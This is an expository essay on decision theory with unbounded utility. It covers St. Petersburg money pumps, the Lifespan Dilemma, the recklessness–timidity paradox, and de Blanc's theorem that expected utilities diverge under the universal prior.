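Players of the naming game regret not having named a different number, but the holder of a St. Petersburg ticket can have regrets even after making the best available choice. Suppose the ticket pays in units of utility and the first head comes on flip 20, so the holder wins 1,048,576 units. If offered a fresh ticket in exchange for this prize, the holder should accept, because the prize is finite and the fresh ticket has infinite expected utility, even though they will almost certainly end up with less. The holder should accept the exchange whenever the first head comes, so they know before the first flip that they will prefer a fresh ticket to whatever they win.

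A gamble with finite expected utility cannot be worth more than every prize it might pay, because a weighted average cannot be higher than all the values being averaged. The philosopher James M. Joyce finds it absurd to prefer a wager to each of its payoffs, because a bettor is supposed to value the wager only for what it pays.

Wei Dai's player is in this position too. If the rules let the player tear up the number and flip again before handing it in, flipping again always looks better. A player who always does so never hands in a number, just as the owner of the EverBetter Wine never drinks it.

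### No price is fair

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) ask how much a buyer called Lin, who values every dollar equally, should bid for a St. Petersburg ticket. She considers a shortened game that stops after n flips and pays nothing if no head has appeared by then. This game is worth $n to her. The full game always pays at least as much and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than $n. Since this holds for every n, the ticket is worth more to her than any finite bid.

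Russell and Isaacs argue that the ticket is not worth an infinite amount either. Suppose Lin has something she values above every finite sum of money, such as a priceless artwork. The ticket is sure to pay only a finite sum, so if she gave up the artwork for it, she would be worse off however the coin landed, which means the artwork is too much to give. Everything she could offer is either worth no more than some finite sum, which is too little, or worth more than all of them, which is too much. Number systems with infinite quantities, such as the hyperreals and the surreals, do not help, because the same argument applies to any value one might assign to the ticket. A fair exchange would have to be for another gamble, such as a second St. Petersburg ticket.

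This is awkward for a theory meant to give every gamble a utility, but it does not yet show that Lin is irrational, because she could still have orderly preferences between the ticket and everything else.

### Fifty dollars for nothing

Russell and Isaacs then describe a situation in which these preferences cost Lin money. She now owns a ticket, A, and does not know its result.

1. A stranger in Long Beach offers to swap A for B, a ticket for the same game played with a different coin, and to add $100. The return taxi fare is $50.
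2. Nobody knows the result of either ticket yet, and they have the same prizes and probabilities. Going and swapping would leave Lin with B + $50, which she prefers to A, so she goes.
3. On the stranger's porch, she reads on her phone that B's first head came on flip 4. B is therefore worth exactly $16, and swapping would give her $116.
4. She still does not know A's result, so A is worth more to her than any finite sum. She keeps it and goes home with A − $50.

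Any other result for B would also have been finite, so it would have led to the same decision. Lin was therefore sure to lose $50 and gain nothing, and she would have been better off staying at home. If the fare were $10,000 and the stranger added $10,050, she would still make the trip and still come home without swapping.

Dollars are convenient here because Lin values each dollar equally. The same steps would work for an agent with a flatter utility function if we used the prizes from Menger's construction and raised or lowered each by a fixed amount of utility.

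### Foreseeing the loss

Lin could avoid this loss by thinking ahead. She knows that she will refuse to swap once she learns B's result, whatever it is. Going to Long Beach therefore means ending up with A − $50, so she should stay at home.

Russell and Isaacs reply with a variant in which foresight is what costs her the money. The stranger is now coming to Lin, who can pay $50 to prevent the meeting. If they meet, the stranger will tell her A's result and then let her swap A for B at a cost of $100. These are her possible plans:

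| Plan | What Lin ends up with |
|---|---|
| Pay to avoid the meeting | A − $50 |
| Meet the stranger and swap | B − $100 |
| Meet the stranger and keep A | A |

Lin knows that A's result will be finite and that, once she learns it, she will prefer B − $100. She therefore expects to swap if she meets the stranger. But she now thinks the two tickets are equally good, so she prefers A − $50 to B − $100 and pays $50 to avoid the meeting. She is paying to avoid free information because she expects to act on it, and however the coins land, she ends up $50 poorer than if she had met the stranger and kept her ticket.

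Lin would lose nothing if she could resolve to keep A and stick to that. Eve needed the same willpower with Satan's apple. Russell and Isaacs regard this remedy as giving up, because decision theory would then guide Lin when she forms the plan but not afterwards.

### Infinitely many outcomes

The pump depends on B having infinitely many possible results. Suppose instead that both games stop after 1,000 flips, so each ticket is worth $1,000 before its result is known. On the porch in Long Beach, Lin would keep A if B had paid $512 or less, and swap if it had paid $1,024 or more. The chance of a swap is only about 1 in 512, so she would probably waste the fare, but the rare large prizes more than make up for this. Setting out with the choice still open is worth about $939 more to her than staying at home.

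One might therefore blame infinity for Lin's loss, as Arntzenius and colleagues do for some similar puzzles. Russell and Isaacs find two arguments in the Arntzenius paper. The first is that when there are infinitely many plans, every plan may be worse than some other, as in the naming game, so choosing a worse one is not a sign of irrationality. This does not apply to Lin, because no other available plan is sure to beat keeping A without paying, and she fails to follow that plan.

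The second argument treats Lin's earlier and later selves like Eve's advisers, none of whom made a mistake. Russell and Isaacs point out that this argument doesn't depend on infinity, so if it excuses Lin, it also excuses people who lose money through a series of choices with only a few possible outcomes. The usual money-pump arguments for expected utility theory would then fail.

Those arguments support the Sure Thing Principle of the statistician Leonard Savage. It says that if a question has finitely many possible answers, and you would consider one option at least as good as another whichever answer you learned, you should consider it at least as good now. If you would also strictly prefer it after learning some answer with positive probability, you should strictly prefer it now. Russell and Isaacs extend this to questions whose infinitely many answers can be listed as a first, a second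 and so on, and call the result the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Lin violates it. She would prefer B whatever result she learned for A, and A whatever result she learned for B, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

They think the extension has the same justification as the original, since questions with infinitely many answers are ordinary. Before you look out of a window, you have no finite list of everything you might see. If it is foolish to let learning one of ten possible facts lead you to follow a plan that is sure to turn out worse, it seems no less foolish when there are infinitely many possible facts.

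Two other arguments for Savage's principle apply here. One is that free information should never make a decision worse in expectation, but Lin pays to avoid it. The other concerns regret and advice. Suppose a friend with Lin's preferences and initial beliefs learns B's result and may only tell her whether to swap. Lin should surely follow this advice, but she already knows that the friend will tell her to keep A, and she would now rather commit to swapping and take the extra money.

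Russell and Isaacs conclude that the standard money-pump and regret arguments for expected utility theory also count against the preferences that generate St. Petersburg gambles. One could resist this conclusion by giving up money-pump arguments altogether, the fallback in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, or by defending expected utility theory on different grounds. Russell and Isaacs concede that some arguments for the theory, including those based on what happens in the long run, do not extend so easily to infinitely many outcomes. Someone who relies on these arguments could accept Savage's principle and reject the extended one, but would still have to explain why Lin's payment to avoid information is acceptable.

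### Infinite utility without the pump

Lin's utility is unbounded. Russell and Isaacs accept that bounding it would solve her problem, but they reject the usual arguments for a bound. The first is that real human beings have bounded utility. Even if they do, a theory of rationality should also cover possible agents who do not. The second is that it is absurd to give up a lot for a tiny chance of a huge prize, but our intuitions about large numbers are unreliable. In one experiment, people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as others offered to save 20,000. The third, also due to Joyce, is that no gamble can have infinite utility, because infinite utility leads to choices that are sure to turn out worse. Russell and Isaacs think this problem arises only from treating infinity as a single value ∞, as in the earlier example of Pascal's wager.

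Their own requirement rules out any endless sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. St. Petersburg gambles draw their prizes from such a sequence. "Twice as good" is relative to a baseline. If the baseline is staying at home, a trip to the aquarium is at least twice as good as a trip to the park when a coin flip between the aquarium and home is at least as good as the park for certain.

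Infinite utilities can satisfy this requirement. Suppose Maggie can only end up at the aquarium, the park or home, and she thinks the aquarium is infinitely better than the park. She always prefers the gamble with the higher chance of the aquarium, and looks at the chance of the park only to break ties. She would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for a one-in-a-million chance of the aquarium. But we can't keep doubling the value of a gamble forever. We can double a small chance of the park until the park is certain, then switch to a small chance of the aquarium and double that until the aquarium is certain. Nothing is better than a guaranteed trip to the aquarium, so Maggie can't face a St. Petersburg gamble.

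Maggie's utilities are pairs of bounded numbers, compared by the first number and, if those are equal, by the second. Russell and Isaacs show that longer lists of bounded numbers, including infinitely long lists, can represent all preferences that satisfy their extended principle, provided the agent can compare any two gambles and does so consistently. For an agent whose utilities are single finite numbers, the requirement is equivalent to a bound on utility.

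They stop short of insisting on the principle, because it also forbids some preferences about very long lives that seem harmless to them.

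## How much probability will an agent trade for a larger prize?

Lin's tickets had infinitely many possible outcomes, but an agent with unbounded utility also faces hard choices when every gamble has only two outcomes, a prize and death. It must decide how small a chance of the prize it will accept if the prize grows enough.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) imagines someone who has an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within the hour. For a penny, Omega offers to replace this with a 79.99992% chance of living for 10^(10^(10^10)) years. The chance of survival falls by only one part in a million, so the person pays. Omega then repeats the offer for free. Each trade changes the lifespan from L years to 10^L years and multiplies the chance of survival by 0.999999.

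After k swaps the chance of survival is 0.8 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᵏ. About 2.3 billion swaps reduce it to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and raise the promised lifespan to a tower of about 2.3 billion tens, but the person is now almost certain to die within the hour. Omega offers to restore the original gamble for another penny. The person pays and is back where they started, two cents poorer.

Yudkowsky built the dilemma on an argument by Wei Dai, who objected that an agent with unbounded utility would give up an 80% chance of a very long life for a 1 in 3↑↑↑3 chance of a sufficiently longer one. Yudkowsky divided this trade into small steps, each of which looks worth taking. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either refuse a particular step or have circular preferences. He admitted that the case confused him.

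His readers disagreed about what to do. One found the final gamble perfectly reasonable. Others would stop once the loss became noticeable, at a survival chance of around 79% or 75%, and another objected that any such limit is arbitrary. An arbitrary limit can still be consistent, depending on how we define it. If the person allows a drop of five percentage points from wherever they start, they could stop at 75%, come back the next day and go down to 70%.

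### Where a flatter utility function stops

Yudkowsky notes that a logarithmic utility function does not help, because the first swap raises the logarithm of the lifespan from ten billion to 10^(10^10). We can work out from the terms of the offers where an agent with an even flatter function would stop, though he does not calculate this himself.

Suppose the agent's utility is the height of the tower (the iterated logarithm of the lifespan), and dying within the hour has utility 0. Utility is 3 at the start and rises by 1 with each swap, so the expected utility after k swaps is

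0.8 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᵏ × (3 + k).

Another swap raises the expected utility only if 4 + k is less than a million, so it grows from 2.4 to a peak of about 294,000 after 999,996 swaps, when the chance of survival is about 29%. The next swap leaves it unchanged, and each one after that lowers it. By 2.3 billion swaps, it would be about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁹¹.

Although this agent's utility is unbounded, it has a best point to stop accepting offers and no reason to regret stopping there. An agent that values every year equally has no such point, and if it accepts an endless series of offers, it is certain to die.

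An agent with the flatter utility function would still take large risks if Omega offered many swaps as a single package. It would accept a package of 15 million swaps, which leaves it about a 1 in 4 million chance of survival. It would also accept Wei Dai's chance of 1 in 3↑↑↑3, provided the promised lifespan was a tower of more than 2.4 × 3↑↑↑3 tens.

Omega can also keep this agent trading by using a notation for faster-growing numbers. In Yudkowsky's second series of offers, the person starts with an 80% chance of living 10↑↑10 years. Omega offers 10↑↑(10↑↑10) years instead, in return for reducing the chance of survival by one part in ten billion. This raises the height of the tower from 10 to 10↑↑10, and the next offer raises it to 10↑↑(10↑↑10), so an agent that counts the height will accept every time.

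One reader suggested making utility the inverse of whatever function Omega uses, and switching to the inverse of Busy Beaver if Omega brings that up. But then the utility of a lifespan could depend on how Omega described it, so the agent would not have a single utility function. If we fix the function in advance, Omega can choose offers that grow faster. Another reader correctly replied that only a bound on utility would prevent this. Omega can keep the agent trading as long as each new prize's utility exceeds the last one's by slightly more than a millionth. If utility is unbounded, there are always such prizes, as there were for Menger's construction.

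Now suppose that utility never exceeds a bound B, that death still has utility 0, and that the first lifespan has utility u. The agent starts with an expected utility of 0.8 × u and accepts no swap that lowers it. If its chance of survival is p, its expected utility is at most p × B, so p must be at least 0.8 × u/B. (This calculation is not in Yudkowsky's post either.) If u is 90% of B, the agent never lets its chance of survival fall below 72%. If u is only a thousandth of B, the minimum is 0.08%, so even an agent with bounded utility may accept a very small chance of survival.

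### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use a similar story with slower growth. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with probability 0.999^50,000. This is about 1.9 in 10²², which agrees with the paper's figure of less than one in 10²¹. (A table in the working-paper version, Beckstead and Thomas (2020), *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, gives the last prize as 10^100,000 years, but 50,000 tenfold increases make 10^50,000.)

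The table compares how four utility functions respond to the three series of offers. It gives the best number of trades for an agent that knows the whole series in advance, followed by the agent's chance of survival. These figures come from the same calculation as before and do not appear in Yudkowsky or in Beckstead and Thomas.

| Utility of n years | Devil: 10 times the years | Omega: 10 to the power of the old lifespan | Omega: tetration |
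|---|---|---|---|
| n | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| log(1 + n) | about 1,000 (37%) | no limit | no limit |
| Iterated logarithm | 10 (99%) | about a million (29%) | no limit |
| Inverse Ackermann | 2 (99.8%) | 2 (just under 80%) | 5 (just under 80%) |

The inverse Ackermann agent would refuse Omega's first exponential swap on its own, because the lifespans before and after it both have utility 3. The second swap takes the lifespan past 2↑↑7 − 3, where utility becomes 4, so the agent would accept the two swaps together. Reaching utility 5 through further swaps of this kind would take far too long. But if Omega offered A(4) years, then A(8), then A(16), the agent's utility would double each time and it would never stop swapping.

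### Recklessness, timidity or non-transitivity

These calculations assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result, which applies to any way of ranking gambles that give a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing. Every such ranking has at least one of three features:

- **Recklessness:** However good a sure prize is, and however tiny a probability, there is some finite prize large enough that the tiny chance of it is better.
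- **Timidity:** However strictly we define a "slight" reduction in probability, there is some prize x, with some probability p, that is at least as good as any finite prize with a certain slightly smaller probability q.
- **Non-transitivity:** Some gamble A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. If the ranking is not timid, we can choose a definition of "slight" such that a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight reduction in its probability. We can therefore start with a sure prize and construct a series of gambles, each better than the last, that brings the probability down to any positive level. With reductions of 0.1%, going from certainty to one in a trillion takes about 27,600 steps. If the ranking is transitive, the last gamble is better than the original sure prize. The same reasoning works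 for every sure prize and every positive probability, so the ranking is reckless.

A series of slight reductions can take the probability below any given positive level, say 10%, even though the reductions could instead get smaller and smaller and never reach it. Under any definition of "slight", a small range of probabilities on either side of 10% must count as close to it. Once the series enters this range, one step can take the probability to 10% and another can take it below.

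An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility for finite prizes has no upper bound, and timid if there is one. A chance p of a prize is better than a sure prize x only if the prize has more than 1/p times the utility of x. Such prizes exist for every x and p only if utility is unbounded.

An agent can be cautious about risk and still be reckless. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. A prize y with probability p then has the value r(p) × U(y), where the function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. For a cautious agent, r(p) may be very small, but it is still positive, so a large enough U(y) will compensate for it.

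Beckstead and Thomas say little about non-transitivity. They are not inclined to accept it, but they think it is reasonable to take it more seriously because their arguments create new problems only for the other two options. The example of the person who paid Omega two pennies shows why non-transitivity is unattractive, at least to anyone who accepts money-pump arguments.

Timidity has drawbacks too. For example, it can make which of two plans for helping people here is better depend on what happens in distant galaxies. Russell (2021) examines this argument in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* ("fanaticism" is another name for recklessness). A reckless agent might seem to be in a better position because, as Francis observes in *Summary*, it can simply maximise the expected amount of whatever it thinks good.

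We can also doubt the intuition that recklessness is wrong. Beckstead and Thomas, like Russell and Isaacs, distrust our intuitions about very large numbers. Anyone who really heard the devil's offer would also have good reason to suspect a trick or a hallucination, and this suspicion could affect our judgement even when the story rules it out. Beckstead and Thomas therefore rest their case against recklessness on two further arguments.

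### A gamble better than all its prizes

The first argument uses two principles for comparing prospects A and B. Under outcome-outcome dominance, A is at least as good as B if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens. Under prospect-outcome dominance, A is better than B if A is better than every possible outcome of B. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent with transitive preferences must violate one of these principles.

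Recklessness implies that, for any prize x₀, there is a prize x₁ such that a ½ chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain. Likewise, a ¼ chance of some prize x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, a ⅛ chance of some prize x₃ is better than x₂ for certain, and so on. For someone who values every year of life equally, the prizes x₀ to x₄ could be 1, 3, 13, 105 and 1,681 years. If utility is the height of a power tower, they could be towers of tens with those heights.

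A gamble could pay x₁ with probability ½, x₂ with probability ¼, and in general xₙ with probability 2⁻ⁿ. By outcome-outcome dominance, this gamble is at least as good as a 2⁻ⁿ chance of xₙ alone, which is better than getting xₙ₋₁ for certain. Since this is true for every n, the gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes. Prospect-outcome dominance then implies that the gamble is better than itself, which is impossible.

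Menger's gamble already had this strange property, but his construction used expected utilities. Beckstead and Thomas assume only recklessness, transitivity and outcome-outcome dominance, so an agent cannot avoid the result by adopting a different reckless decision theory. It would have to give up one of the two dominance principles, and Beckstead and Thomas find outcome-outcome dominance harder to reject.

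The argument needs a gamble with infinitely many prizes, but every gamble offered by the devil or Omega has two outcomes. Someone who thinks a theory of choice need only cover finite gambles can therefore be reckless and keep both principles. That restriction seems hard to justify to me if, as Russell and Isaacs argue, questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary.

### Infinite prizes

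The second argument is that recklessness leads to an obsession with infinite prizes. Suppose a reckless agent must choose between a century of happy life for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of living forever. Some finite lifespan is long enough that a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is better than the century. Living forever is better still, so the agent should give up the century for the chance of eternity. The same argument works for any finite life and any positive probability.

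If living forever is better than any finite life, an agent whose utility for finite lives is unbounded cannot assign living forever a finite utility, whereas a bounded utility function can assign it the upper bound.

Infinite prizes also change how the agent responds to evidence. In their working paper, Beckstead and Thomas note that a reckless agent will give up on any particular finite prize if the evidence makes it improbable enough. It will give up on an infinite prize only if it is certain that the prize is unattainable.

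With one further assumption, the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher chance of the infinite prize. The assumption, which Beckstead and Thomas call eventwise dominance, is that A is better than B if it is at least as good when some proposition is true and better when that proposition is false. Compare these two gambles:

- A gives eternity with probability 2 in a million, and otherwise nothing.
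- B gives eternity with probability 1 in a million, and otherwise a trillion happy years.

We can suppose that A gives eternity whenever B does, so the two are equally good in those cases. In every other case, B gives a trillion years and A gives about a one-in-a-million chance of eternity. The agent prefers that chance, so A is better overall, even though A almost certainly gives nothing and B gives at least a trillion years.

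A similar argument applies to the gamble with prizes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. A reckless agent that accepts eventwise dominance will prefer any positive chance of playing this gamble to any guaranteed finite prize, even though all of the gamble's prizes are finite.

Beckstead and Thomas think that cosmology leaves infinite prizes possible and that our actions could easily affect their probability. An agent obsessed with these prizes might devote everything to raising that probability, or be unable to tell which actions raise it. In their working paper, they suggest that the effects could cancel out for small decisions, because buying cake seems no more likely than buying ice cream to lead to an infinite prize.

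For larger decisions, they suggest that helping future generations to survive and flourish may be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite prizes. A flourishing civilisation would contain many good lives and would be better able to find an infinite prize, if one exists. The agent would often act sensibly, but for strange reasons. Its main reason not to smoke would be the hope of living until someone discovered how to provide infinite value, and the suffering caused by lung cancer would hardly matter.

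An agent may also have to choose between a finite prize and a chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that no infinite prize is possible. They can create a finite utopia or keep looking for an infinite prize. If they are obsessed with infinite prizes, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue as long as they have any doubt that such a prize is impossible.

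### A small doubt can be enough

Someone might accept timidity and still have some doubt about it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on a popular view of how to handle such doubts, this person should be reckless anyway.

The argument assumes that the person and every theory of value they take seriously rank gambles by expected utility. It also assumes that the person prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B according to every theory and better according to at least one. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight positive. If larger prizes are better according to every theory, and one theory's utility function is unbounded, then the person's is unbounded too.

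For example, suppose one theory never assigns a life more than 100 units of utility and another assigns it one unit per year. The person gives the first theory a weight of 0.999 and the second 0.001. A sure century has a utility of at most 100. A life of 10²⁰ years has a utility of at least 10¹⁷, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is worth at least 100,000. Giving the second theory a smaller positive weight would only increase the number of years needed for the gamble to be worth more than the sure century.

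Beckstead and Thomas accept that this may be a reason to reject the popular view instead. One alternative is to follow only the theory one finds most probable, which would allow someone who mostly believes in timidity to remain timid. But the second most probable theory would then have no influence, even when two options are equally good according to the most probable theory.

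## What if every computable world has some probability?

Menger's gamble, the devil's tickets and Omega's swaps all need somebody to make an offer. An agent with unbounded utility can face such a gamble without any offer if it gives some probability to every world that a computer program could describe. Short programs can describe some worlds with enormous prizes, so the probabilities of those worlds are not very small compared with the prizes. The agent's ordinary uncertainty about the future is therefore already a gamble without a finite expected utility.

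### The universal prior

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it has any evidence. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior, which depends on program length. It uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. The Kolmogorov complexity of n, written K(n), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints n. The universal prior gives n a probability proportional to 2^(−K(n)), so each extra bit halves the probability. Up to a constant factor, this is also the probability that a computer prints n when coin flips determine the bits of its program, as Tadaki explains in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (2008).

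The quantities 2^(−K(n)) add up to less than 1, so we divide them by their total to get probabilities. This multiplies every expected utility by the same constant, which cannot make an infinite one finite, so we can ignore it here. The choice of language also makes little difference, because switching to another universal language changes K(n) by at most a fixed number of bits and the prior by at most a fixed factor.

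A larger number is not always more complex. A short program can print a googolplex, because "write a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros" is a short instruction. Most thousand-digit numbers have no description much shorter than their digits, which take about 3,300 bits. The universal prior therefore makes a googolplex far more probable than a typical thousand-digit number.

The same idea works for hypotheses about the world. A hypothesis is a program that computes what will happen, and shorter programs get more probability.

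The prior is "universal" because, for any computable prior, it gives every number at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the computable prior gives it. The fraction depends on the other prior but not on the number. The same holds if a program can only approximate the other prior from below, with estimates that rise towards the right values.

### A thick tail

Let BB(k) be the largest number that a program of at most k bits can print, a version of the Busy Beaver function that counts bits of program instead of states. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K(BB(k)), is then at most k, so the universal prior gives BB(k) a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ.

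No computable prior gives this much probability to such large numbers. For any computable prior, let N(k) be a number above which less than 2⁻ᵏ of the probability remains. A program can find such a number by adding up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on until the total exceeds 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. N is therefore computable, so BB(k) is larger than N(2k) for all large enough k. For these k, the computable prior leaves less than 2⁻²ᵏ of its probability above BB(k), while the universal prior gives at least 2⁻ᵏ to BB(k) alone.

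For an agent whose utility equals the number, BB(k) therefore adds at least BB(k)/2ᵏ to the expected utility. These terms soon become enormous. A flatter utility function would shrink them, perhaps enough to make the sum finite.

### De Blanc's theorem

For utility functions that a computer can calculate, Peter de Blanc showed that this hope fails. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, describes an agent that gives a number to an unknown environment and gets a number back. We can think of the input as an action and the output as its result. The agent has tried finitely many inputs so far and remembers the outputs. The theorem has three conditions:

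- The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that returns an output for every input and agrees with the outputs seen so far. It may also consider uncomputable functions.
- In a numbered list of all programs, some computable function assigns a number to every program. If the program computes one of these hypotheses, the number is positive and no larger than the hypothesis's probability. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
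- Some computable function of the output is unbounded and never exceeds the agent's utility in absolute value. The utility function itself need not be computable.

The universal prior satisfies the second condition because any program for a hypothesis, even a needlessly long one, gives a lower bound on the hypothesis's probability. An unbounded computable utility function satisfies the third because it is its own lower bound.

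De Blanc concludes that if a computable utility function is unbounded, the sum that defines expected utility does not converge for any input the agent has not yet tried. The sum is infinite if utility is never negative, and it may have no value if utility takes both signs, because huge positive and negative terms keep occurring. A bounded utility function always has finite expected utilities, so under this kind of prior a computable utility function has them exactly when it is bounded.

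The proof starts with a function similar to the Busy Beaver function. Suppose the agent is considering an untried input a. Let B(j) be the largest number printed by any program numbered 0 to j that halts when given a.

1. B exceeds any computable function f infinitely often. Suppose it exceeded f only finitely many times. Adding a large enough constant to f would then give a computable function F that is above B everywhere. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number in the list, so there is a program, say number p, that prints F(p). But B(p) is at least as large as anything program p prints, so B(p) is at least F(p), which is a contradiction.
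2. De Blanc turns each program j into a hypothesis. For inputs already tried, the hypothesis repeats the known outputs. For any other input, it runs program j on a and gets a number M. Then it goes through the possible outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds one with a utility of at least M in absolute value, and returns that one. The search always ends because utility is unbounded. If program j halts on a, this hypothesis is computable and fits everything the agent has seen, so it has positive probability. One of the programs 0 to j prints B(j), and the hypothesis made from it has a utility of at least B(j).
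3. Turning programs into hypotheses is a mechanical procedure, so by the second condition we can also compute a whole number q(j) such that every hypothesis made from programs 0 to j has a probability of at least 1/q(j). By step 1, B(j) is at least q(j) for infinitely many j. Each time, some hypothesis with a probability of at least 1/q(j) has a utility of at least q(j), so it contributes at least 1 to the sum in absolute value.

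Because B(j) grows without limit, each hypothesis can account for only finitely many of these cases. The sum therefore has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it cannot converge.

### Why flat utility functions do not help

The theorem covers the logarithm, the iterated logarithm and the inverse Ackermann function, since all three are computable and unbounded. If utility equals the output, the search in step 2 for a utility of at least M stops at M. If utility is the inverse Ackermann function of the output, the search continues to A(M), which takes far longer. But the prior depends on a program's length, not its running time. The instruction "find an output with a utility of at least M" is about equally short in both cases, apart from the fixed number of bits that define the utility function.

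*The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a draft on the same problem, describes a family of programs. Each contains a record of everything the agent has observed, followed by a simulation of one long happy human life. It computes m↑↑↑m for some number m and runs the simulation that many times. The record and the simulation take a huge number of bits, C, which is the same for every m. Specifying m takes about log₂ m more bits, so the program's prior probability is about 2⁻ᶜ/m. For someone who values every happy life equally, the program with m = 3 contributes about 2⁻ᶜ × 3↑↑↑3 / 3 to expected utility. This would be far too large to write out even if C were a googol, and the terms for larger m are larger still.

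For an agent that values happy lives by the inverse Ackermann function, these programs barely matter, because three arrows give a utility of only about 4. But we can change them to compute A(2ᵐ) instead. The utility is then 2ᵐ and the probability is still about 2⁻ᶜ/m, with a different constant C. The contributions, about 2⁻ᶜ × 2ᵐ/m, grow without limit once m is well above C. (A self-delimiting language needs slightly more than log₂ m bits to specify m, which does not change the result.)

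This simpler argument is enough for the universal prior. De Blanc uses a Busy Beaver function because his conditions also allow priors that penalise length much more heavily. For instance, an agent could make the probability of an L-bit program proportional to 1/A(L). The sum would still have infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, because B grows faster than any computable penalty.

### An attempted counterexample

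One reader tried to refute the theorem with an agent whose utility equals the output. This agent considers a list of functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. It gives fᵢ a probability of 3/4ⁱ, and fᵢ never returns more than 2ⁱ. The expected utility of any input is then at most

3/4 × 2 + 3/16 × 4 + 3/64 × 8 + … = 1½ + ¾ + ⅜ + … = 3.

The arithmetic is right, but the agent gives no probability to any function outside the list. A computable function could agree with f₄ on every input tried so far and return completely different numbers for all the others. It would fit the evidence just as well as f₄ does, so de Blanc's first condition requires the agent to give it positive probability. The reader eventually accepted this objection.

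The example illustrates one way to escape the theorem, which is to rule out most computable hypotheses from the start. An agent might assign zero probability to the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day but one. It would then be certain that the hypothesis is false, and no evidence could change its mind.

Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion would be to divide the probability of each hypothesis by the utility it implies. De Blanc's second condition excludes this, though less obviously. It requires a computable function that gives an answer for every program on the list, but finding the utility a hypothesis implies means running its program, and some programs never halt. A prior that penalises large stakes can fail this condition, so the theorem doesn't settle whether such a prior would be reasonable.

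### Acting again and again

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. In each cycle, the agent chooses an action and receives a perception, which may depend on all its actions so far. It compares policies, each of which specifies an action for every possible history. Its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions.

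No program can read an infinite sequence, so de Blanc needs a new version of the third condition. Utility is "computably unbounded from above" if, for some sequences, a program can read the beginning and compute a lower bound on the utility of every continuation, and if these bounds have no upper limit. Suppose an agent watches a lamp, and its utility is the number of days before the lamp first goes out, or 0 if it never does. Once the lamp has gone out on day 1,000, the utility is fixed whatever happens next. The same is true for any other day, so the bounds have no upper limit.

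If utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is either −∞ or undefined, and if it is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is undefined. The proof again constructs hypotheses that reproduce everything the agent has perceived so far and then continue with a very valuable sequence, so that their utilities are at least B(j). Each hypothesis gives the past perceptions probability 1, so the evidence cannot have reduced its probability.

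These environments ignore what the agent does, so they contribute equally to every policy. One might hope to subtract the contributions and compare what remains. But there are also computable environments that provide the valuable sequence only if the agent's next action is to press the left button, and others that require the right button. The difference between the two policies then has infinitely many terms of 1 or more and infinitely many of −1 or less, so it has no value either. (De Blanc does not discuss this variant, but his construction needs only a small change to produce it.)

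In the abstract, de Blanc admits to "maybe one not-so-plausible assumption". In the paper, the assumption he finds most questionable is that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares it to supposing that people care about how their family and friends appear to them, and not about the family and friends themselves. Without this assumption, he says, the answer depends on the utility function. The assumption matters less than it may seem, because the sum also diverges in *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, where the programs produce happy lives that the agent never perceives.

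De Blanc lists four possible responses. The agent could care about more than its perceptions, consider fewer environments, have an uncomputable utility function, or have a bounded one. He thinks a bounded function may be the simplest response. An uncomputable function would keep utility unbounded and leave the prior as it is.

### How flat is flat enough?

De Blanc suggests Kolmogorov complexity, K, as an example of an uncomputable utility function, and claims that every policy would then have finite expected utility. This does not contradict his theorem, because no unbounded computable function stays below K. That result is Andrei Kolmogorov's and appears in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010).

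The claim is correct for the example prior in de Blanc's paper, which gives the i-th program in a list a weight of 2⁻ⁱ. A program of L bits appears at around position 2^L, so its weight is about 2^(−2^L). The claim is false for the universal prior, under which the expected value of K(n) is infinite. Tadaki proves this as part of a result about entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For this prior, entropy is the same as the expected value of K(n), apart from constants.

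To prove this, suppose the expected value were a finite number E. The weights K(n) × 2^(−K(n))/E would then add up to 1 and form a new prior, which a program could approximate from below by looking for shorter and shorter programs. The universal prior gives every number at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any such prior gives it. But the new prior gives n exactly K(n)/E times its universal weight, and this factor has no upper limit, so E cannot be finite.

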